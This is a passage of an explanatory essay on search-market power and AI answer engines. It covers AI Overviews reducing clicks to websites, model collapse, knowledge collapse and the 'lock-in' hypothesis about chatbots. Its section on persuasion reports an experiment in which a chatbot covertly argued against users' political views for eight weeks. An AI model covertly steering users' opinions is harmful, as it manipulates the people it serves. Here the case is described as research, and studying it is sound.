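| Recipients | Approved competitors in search or AI | Rival search engines and AI chatbots |
| Data | Parts of the index, some click and query data | Daily search records, including the user's region |
| Price | Marginal cost | Based on cost |
| Period | Six years | Five years of access |

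Google argued that the EU's decision would expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation. This is a real difficulty, because the unusual queries that reveal the most about people are also the most useful to a rival. A search that combines a surname, a village and an illness might identify someone, and a small search engine has no data on queries like that. Every search engine already handles common queries such as "weather Paris" well, and these identify nobody. Rijo reports that Google had wanted to remove more than 90% of unique queries and that the Commission refused. Removing them would have protected privacy but also taken away much of the benefit of sharing the data.

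### Power over what people find

Market share only partly measures a ranking system's power. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) combines two older ideas. Information power comes from choosing and ordering the options people see, as a film critic does. Intermediation power comes from standing between businesses and their customers, as a telephone company does. A platform has recommendation power when it has both, so that it steers people's choices and businesses cannot easily reach those people another way. A booking site has this power over a hotel that gets most of its guests through the site, even if those guests use several booking sites for other trips.

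Franck and Peitz compare real recommendations with those of an independent adviser and list 15 other aims a platform may have. It might want to sell its own products, collect fees from sellers, learn about users' preferences or protect its own position as a gateway. Some aims, such as safety, can benefit users. Regulators face a difficulty because one ranking can fit several aims. If a site puts an expensive hotel first, neither the user nor the hotel can tell from the page whether the hotel is the best match, whether it pays a higher commission, or whether the site is testing how much the user will spend.

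They conclude that the Digital Markets Act restricts some uses of this power but does not regulate the power itself. Their paper offers definitions but no measurements. Performative power, a measure of how much a platform can change its users' behaviour, could supply some of them. In theory, competition limits performative power. Hardt and colleagues proved that in a simple model a monopoly has the most, and two firms offering identical services may have none. The result assumes that users switch as soon as one service treats them worse than the other. If a third of users never reconsider their search engine, as Allcott and colleagues estimate, the first firm would keep considerable power even against a competitor of equal quality.

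### Leaders that lost their place

Newcomers have overtaken established search engines and social networks, which should not be possible if a company's model had really become the thing it modelled. Vaheesan recalls that AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos were well-known search engines before Google overtook them. MySpace had far more users than Facebook when Facebook began. Aral and colleagues cite evidence that Facebook won by recruiting groups of college friends, whereas MySpace's users had looser connections. New users cared about how many of their own friends had joined, and on a single campus that number could be higher for Facebook.

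These examples come from young markets, where many people had not yet chosen a service, so they don't show that an established leader is easy to displace. Google has led web search for more than two decades.

TikTok is better evidence, because it grew when Facebook, Instagram and YouTube already had enormous audiences. It reported a billion monthly users in September 2021. Its main feed is based largely on what a person has watched and includes many videos by strangers, so a newcomer can enjoy it without having friends there. TikTok could therefore compete for Facebook users' time without copying Facebook's social graph. It also did not have to replace Facebook, because many people use both.

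People are less inclined to use several search engines than several social networks. Only 6.6% of the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment made more than a tenth of their searches on a second search engine. Another social network gives people different posts and friends, while a second search engine mostly gives them another list of the same web pages. Search may be more concentrated than social media partly because search engines are more alike than social networks, which has nothing to do with either kind of service having become what it models.

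OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users of its AI assistant, ChatGPT, in September 2026, less than four years after launching it. That was up from 100 million in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI reached this size without decades of search logs like Google's, which is evidence against the idea that the market for knowledge already had a permanent winner. But the figures don't show how many of these people search less on Google, and an assistant that learns from a billion users could develop a data feedback effect of its own.

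Google has also followed its rival into the new market. In October 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, said the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's weekly count, because it includes people who use the app only once a month. Google's control of Android could help Gemini the way default placement helped its search engine. The Commission found that other companies' assistants could not work as well on Android phones as Gemini did, and in July 2026 it ordered Google to let people start those assistants by voice and to let the assistants carry out tasks in other apps.

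## Search engines that write the answer, from 2022

OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, answers questions in its own words instead of listing pages that might contain the answer. Google then added written answers to search itself. Its AI Overviews are short summaries that usually appear above the ordinary results. According to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), they became part of the default search page in the US in May 2024 and reached more than 100 countries by early 2025. A separate option, AI Mode, replaces the list of results with a conversation.

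On an ordinary results page, the search engine chooses the order, but other people write almost everything the user reads. When the search engine writes an answer, one company's system maintains the index, selects the pages and composes the text. The objection that Google is only an "oracle of redirection" doesn't apply to someone who reads only the summary. Written answers bring search closer than ever to Dyson's description of it, although they still depend on pages that other people wrote.

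### From a question to a paragraph

Suppose someone asks Google whether lemon trees will grow indoors in Norway. The answer takes about five steps:

1. **Triggering.** Google's software decides whether to write a summary at all. Google says it does so where a summary adds something to the ordinary results and where it has high confidence in the quality, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that the company does not publish its criteria.
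2. **Fan-out.** The software splits the question into several narrower searches and runs them at the same time, as a Google search director explained in an interview reported by Search Engine Journal. Here they might cover winter daylight in Norway, dwarf lemon varieties and room temperature.
3. **Retrieval.** Google's ranking systems find pages in the index for each of these searches.
4. **Composition.** A version of Google's language model, Gemini, uses the retrieved pages to write one answer. Engineers call this combination of looking up and writing retrieval-augmented generation.
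5. **Citation.** The page shows links to some of the sources. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the models look for more supporting pages while they are generating the response, so a cited page may support a sentence without having supplied it.

Ranking still matters, because a page that the retrieval step misses cannot contribute to the answer. But the user no longer compares the pages. A click on the third result used to suggest that it looked better than the first two. A user who reads a summary and leaves provides no such comparison, and the search engine may not be able to tell whether they were satisfied or gave up.

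### Clicks that no longer happen

The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Americans clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same figures and adds that people clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. It also states that these data cannot establish what caused the difference. Summaries appear more often for some kinds of question than others, and someone looking up the date of the next full moon might not have clicked on a result even without a summary.

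Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment with 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed an extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual, and a third group went to AI Mode for every search.

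The extension recorded when Google would have shown a summary, even when the extension hid it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without one. Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches. *No Cure Without Evidence* (Radsch, 2026) reports that on these searches, summaries cut clicks to other websites from 0.62 to 0.37 per search, or about 40%. The share of searches that ended without a click to any website rose from 54% to 73%. On searches that did not trigger a summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the difference.

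Clicks fell mainly when the summary appeared at the top of the page, and the top three results lost the most. Links inside the summaries made up for little of the loss; Agarwal and Sen found that they supplied about 8% of clicks. People searched and clicked on advertisements as often as before.

The AI Mode group visited other websites even less, but many of its members dropped out or installed software to get the ordinary results back. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode best, so this comparison is much weaker.

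In a survey after the experiment, people who had seen AI Overviews did not find it easier to get information than people who hadn't. Radsch, of the Open Markets Institute, which criticizes Google, concludes that the summaries "give users nothing". This is too strong, since a general question about two weeks of searching could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search. Participants also had many months to get used to the summaries before the experiment, so it measured the effect of removing them, which may differ from the effect of introducing them.

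### Google's reply

In August 2025, Google's head of search wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that total clicks from ordinary results to websites were "relatively stable" compared with the year before. Reid said that people were searching more and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks after which users do not quickly return. Reid also said that reports of dramatic losses often relied on flawed methods.

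Total clicks can stay stable even if clicks per search fall a lot, as long as people search more. If summaries appear on 42% of searches and remove 0.25 clicks from each, Google sends websites about one fewer click for every ten searches, counting those with and without summaries. If searches without a summary also produce 0.62 clicks each, total clicks would fall by 17%, and the number of searches would have to grow by about 20% to make up for it. Agarwal and Sen found no such growth within two weeks, but their experiment could not detect a change in habits over several years.

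Their evidence addresses the claim about quality more directly. In Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid says that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which people open a page, take one fact and leave. If four of a website's ten visitors bounced and the summary kept only those four away, the bounce rate would drop from 40% to zero. In the experiment, visitors bounced just as often and stayed just as long with summaries as without them, so the summaries seem to have removed long visits as well as short ones.

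On 1 December 2026 Google began showing website owners how many clicks they receive from its AI features. It said these features send "billions of clicks" to the web every week, and that half of the sites appearing in them daily have a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Schwartz (2026) quotes the statement with some amusement in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*. When Google gave a similar weekly figure in July, Southern (2026) noted in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* that nobody outside the company could check it. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, examined the new reports for several websites and found that most did not have a higher click-through rate in the AI features, though these sites were not a fair sample of the web.

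Even if the claim is true, it doesn't answer the complaint. Suppose a page used to appear in 1,000 lists of results and get 20 clicks, a rate of 2%. Now it also appears in 100 AI summaries and gets 3 clicks from them, a rate of 3%, while its clicks from the lists fall to 12. The click rate is higher in the summaries, but the page's total clicks have fallen by a quarter, from 20 to 15.

The evidence came too late for the American search case. Because no publisher had testified, the judge declined in his 2025 ruling on remedies to give publishers a way to keep their pages out of Google's AI products. Competition authorities in the EU, Britain, Brazil and India are still examining AI search. One proposal would let each publisher opt out of the summaries, but Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would bring back many readers. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write the summary from other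 newspapers' articles and show it above the link to the newspaper that withdrew.

### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Researchers can measure the effect on one large source, Wikipedia, because it publishes how many visits each article receives from search engines. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English articles with their German and French versions from December 2023 to December 2024. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, where AI Overviews launched in May 2024, while most readers of the German and French editions live in European countries that did not yet have them.

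This method is called difference-in-differences, and the averages show how it works:

| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December to April | May to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Both editions lost visits, perhaps partly because people read less in summer. English articles kept 84.3% of their visits, but would have kept 89.2% if they had followed the German trend. They therefore had about 5.5% fewer visits than that trend would predict. The same comparison with French gives 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

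If the whole effect came from American readers, their visits fell by roughly 14%. That is probably too high, because Google introduced the summaries in other countries with many English readers before the end of 2024. It is still far below the 40% in the experiment, but the 40% applies only to searches that produced a summary.

The method assumes that nothing else affected English readers differently after May 2024. But an American election took place in those months, for example, and American use of chatbots may have grown faster than European use. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google also disputes the measure of visits. The random assignment in Agarwal and Sen's experiment rules out outside causes like the election, while the Wikipedia study covers about half a million articles and millions of ordinary readers. Both studies find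 an effect in the same direction.

In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported a broader decline. *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (Miller, 2025) reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. The foundation had improved its bot detection before making the comparison, because some apparent readers had turned out to be software. Miller blamed AI answers and younger people moving to social video, but this before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

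While some sites have lost activity, Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews, according to a study by Zhang and others that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite. Google's summaries often cite Reddit, which otherwise seldom ranks near the top of search results. Publishers had earlier complained about Google News too, but traffic to Spanish publishers fell when the service closed in Spain. Google News sent people to articles through linked headlines, whereas a complete AI answer can make reading the article unnecessary.

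*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that posting on Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites and to mathematics forums. Users of the Russian and Chinese sites had limited access to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Some Russian and Chinese programmers found ways to use ChatGPT anyway, so the true effect may be larger.

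Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users also posted less, and that posts of all levels of quality became rarer, not just trivial questions. A programmer who gets help from a chatbot may be better off, but the exchange is no longer on a public website where the next programmer with the same problem, or a company that wants to train a rival model, could find it. The chatbot's owner may keep a record of it.

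### A bell curve that learns from itself

As people publish less text and models generate more, a larger share of the text available for training new models comes from older ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting damage to new models "model collapse". Rare content disappears from their output first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

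The simplest case needs no language at all. Start with a bell curve whose variance, a measure of its spread, is 1. Then repeat three steps:

1. Draw 100 random numbers from the curve.
2. Calculate their average and their variance.
3. Throw away the old curve and use a new one with that average and variance.

The variance in step 2 is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own average. The 100 numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true centre of the curve, so this calculation comes out 1% too low on average. After t rounds,

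expected variance = (1 − 1/100)ᵗ

which is about 0.37 after 100 rounds. Most runs do worse than that. A few lucky ones keep a wide curve and pull the average up, but the typical variance after 100 rounds is only about 0.13. The centre also wanders, usually by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

The loss is greatest at the edges. About one number in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the centre of the original curve, but only about one in 1,000 lies that far out in a curve with the same centre and a variance of 0.37. If the numbers stood for medical cases, the record would still include the common illnesses but would lose nearly all the rare ones.

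Shumailov and colleagues found something similar in a small language model. They first trained it on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text that the previous one had written. Given a passage about medieval church towers to continue, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models deteriorated much less when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

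### Keeping the human data

The main reply is that developers can keep the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared models trained only on the latest machine-made data with models trained on everything so far, including the original human data. Errors grew from round to round when models used only the latest data. For models trained on all the data, the researchers proved in a simple statistical setting that the error stays within a fixed limit however many rounds there are, and they found the same pattern in experiments with text, images and molecules.

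The bell curve shows why. The collection starts with 100 human numbers. Each round adds 100 numbers drawn from the current curve and fits the next curve to the whole collection. The tenth batch is only a tenth of the collection, so it can't reduce the variance much. The expected loss of variance in round k is 1/(100k²), which is 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.01% in the tenth. The losses add up to less than 1.7% however many rounds are run, so the expected variance stays above 0.98 even when the human numbers make up a tiny part of the collection.

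A regular supply of new human data also keeps the variance from shrinking to zero. If 10 of the 100 numbers in each round come from new human data and the other 90 from the latest curve, the expected variance settles at about 0.95. In the urn model, the few listeners who ignored the chart had a similar effect on the popularity of songs.

The reply suggests that complete collapse is unlikely for companies that keep their archives. But the collection in the first version never gains any information beyond the original 100 numbers. This is harmless if the world stays the same, but a programming language released next year will have no old human questions to preserve. If programmers discuss it only with chatbots, keeping all of Stack Overflow's archive will not help.

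Search engines could also make machine-written text more prominent than its share of the web. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used language models to rewrite human passages without changing their meaning, then mixed the two versions in one collection. Retrieval systems that use neural networks tended to rank the machine-written version higher, but older keyword-matching methods did not. One proposed explanation is that language models write in more predictable phrases, which the neural networks process more easily and wrongly score as more relevant.

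An answer engine with this bias would draw more on machine-written pages, and its answers might end up on new pages that it could then retrieve. But Dai and colleagues tested research systems on standard collections, and nobody outside Google knows how strong the bias is in Google's results.

### Words and rare knowledge

People also pick up words from language models. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) identified words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, such as "delve" and "meticulous". They then searched for these words in transcripts of academic talks on YouTube and, in a later version, hundreds of thousands of podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, speakers used the words noticeably more often than expected from earlier trends.

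Some speakers were probably reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, which would make the finding less interesting. This objection is weaker for the podcasts, because most people on them talk without a script. Speakers may also have picked up the words from each other. In either case, recordings of speech are no longer entirely independent of the models, and a new model trained on them will be trained partly on earlier models' vocabulary. But a change in vocabulary doesn't show a change in opinion.

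In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) models people who can either sample from the full range of knowledge or get a cheaper answer from an AI system that covers only the middle of the range. Everyone's recent samples form the public's picture of the world. In the model, this picture ends up 2.3 times further from the truth when the AI answer costs 20% less than when there is no discount.

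In the model, unusual knowledge drops out of circulation because people save effort and too few of them look for it, even if nobody believes anything false. But people in the model can notice that rare knowledge has become valuable and start looking for it again, which limits the damage. The result also depends on the assumption that AI systems leave out unusual knowledge. A chatbot that answers without searching may well do so, but a search engine that splits a question into several narrow searches could retrieve an obscure page that the user would never have reached. No experiment has yet measured which effect is larger.

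### Can a chatbot lock in a belief?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the feedback loop between chatbots and their users can make a whole population permanently confident of something false. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations, but some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest.

In the mathematical model, many users and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes a noisy measurement in every round. The AI combines the users' beliefs and sends everyone the result, which the users combine with their own evidence. They mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source, although its result is based partly on their beliefs, so they count their own evidence again.

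Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. With N − 1 users, lock-in happens if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 users, λ₁ is 0.2 and λ₂ is 0.1. One unit of evidence from one user reaches the AI as 0.2 units and returns to each user as 0.02 units, or 2 units in total. Each trip around the loop doubles the total, so early evidence soon outweighs any new measurements. With 40 users, the total would be 0.8 units, so the repeated evidence would shrink with each trip and everyone would eventually reach the truth.

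With millions of users, the condition is easy to meet only if the weight the AI gives each user stays the same as the number of users grows. If the AI takes an average instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means users would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. In the theorem, "false" means only that the final belief is not exactly right. If 100 people make independent errors, the belief they lock in may be very close to the truth. The danger is greater when many of them start with the same mistake, such as a popular myth about nutrition.

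In the simulation, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people held views on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good. The authority saw all their views and summarised them. Over many rounds, the group converged on a single position near one end of the scale. But the simulated people received no outside evidence, and the researchers had told them to update their views according to how much they trusted the authority. The result may reflect how that language model follows such instructions more than how people change their minds.

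The real data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT through another website. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. They also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it turned downward at all three switches they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed declines, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

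This is weak evidence for the loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, including what it is good at, so people may immediately start using it for different tasks. The dates cannot show whether the change happened because the new model had learned from its users. The messages also don't show what people believe, since someone who asks for help with an essay on abortion may hold any view about it. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They suggest a better test that uses a browser extension to randomly alter a chatbot's replies.

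### Covert and open persuasion

Persuasion experiments test one link in the loop, the chatbot's influence on the user. The most relevant, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), studied 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point by the end, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

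Attention probably explains much of the contrast. In the open conversation, people spent the whole time on the policy, while in the covert version they mostly used the chatbot for other things. A company trying to slip a political opinion into everyday answers would therefore have achieved little in two months. But the experiment covered only one policy and people who already had a view on it. Someone asking about an unfamiliar subject might be easier to influence, as the undecided voters in the search experiments were.

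Chatbots can persuade people about politics. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But the lock-in hypothesis requires chatbots to make people more certain of what they already think. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days but showed no sign of being able to increase it. This counts against lock-in, at least for political opinions that people already hold. It doesn't rule out a slower process in which people with no opinion all adopt the same one.

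### Answers that were not in the index

AI systems now produce some results that no search engine could have retrieved, because nobody had written them before. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. The problem, which concerns the limits of efficient calculation, had been open since the late 1970s. The concepts of model collapse and knowledge collapse don't cover such results, because they describe AI output as a copy of what people have already written, with some of the detail missing.

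The proofs also come in a form that a computer program can check line by line. The result doesn't depend on how many people believe the theorem or how often a model has repeated it, so the check is an independent test, much as doctors' counts of patients were for Google's flu estimates. When a model is trained on its own proofs after the program has removed the wrong ones, each round of checking adds information from outside the model, unlike the bell curve, which had only its own samples to learn from.

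Mathematics and software are unusually easy to check in this way. No proof checker can establish whether a restaurant has changed hands, what a witness saw or how a new drug affects people over ten years. To answer such questions, a system needs a record of what someone observed or an instrument measured. Reporters, researchers and volunteers produce many of these records, and some of them publish on websites that AI summaries now give people less reason to visit.
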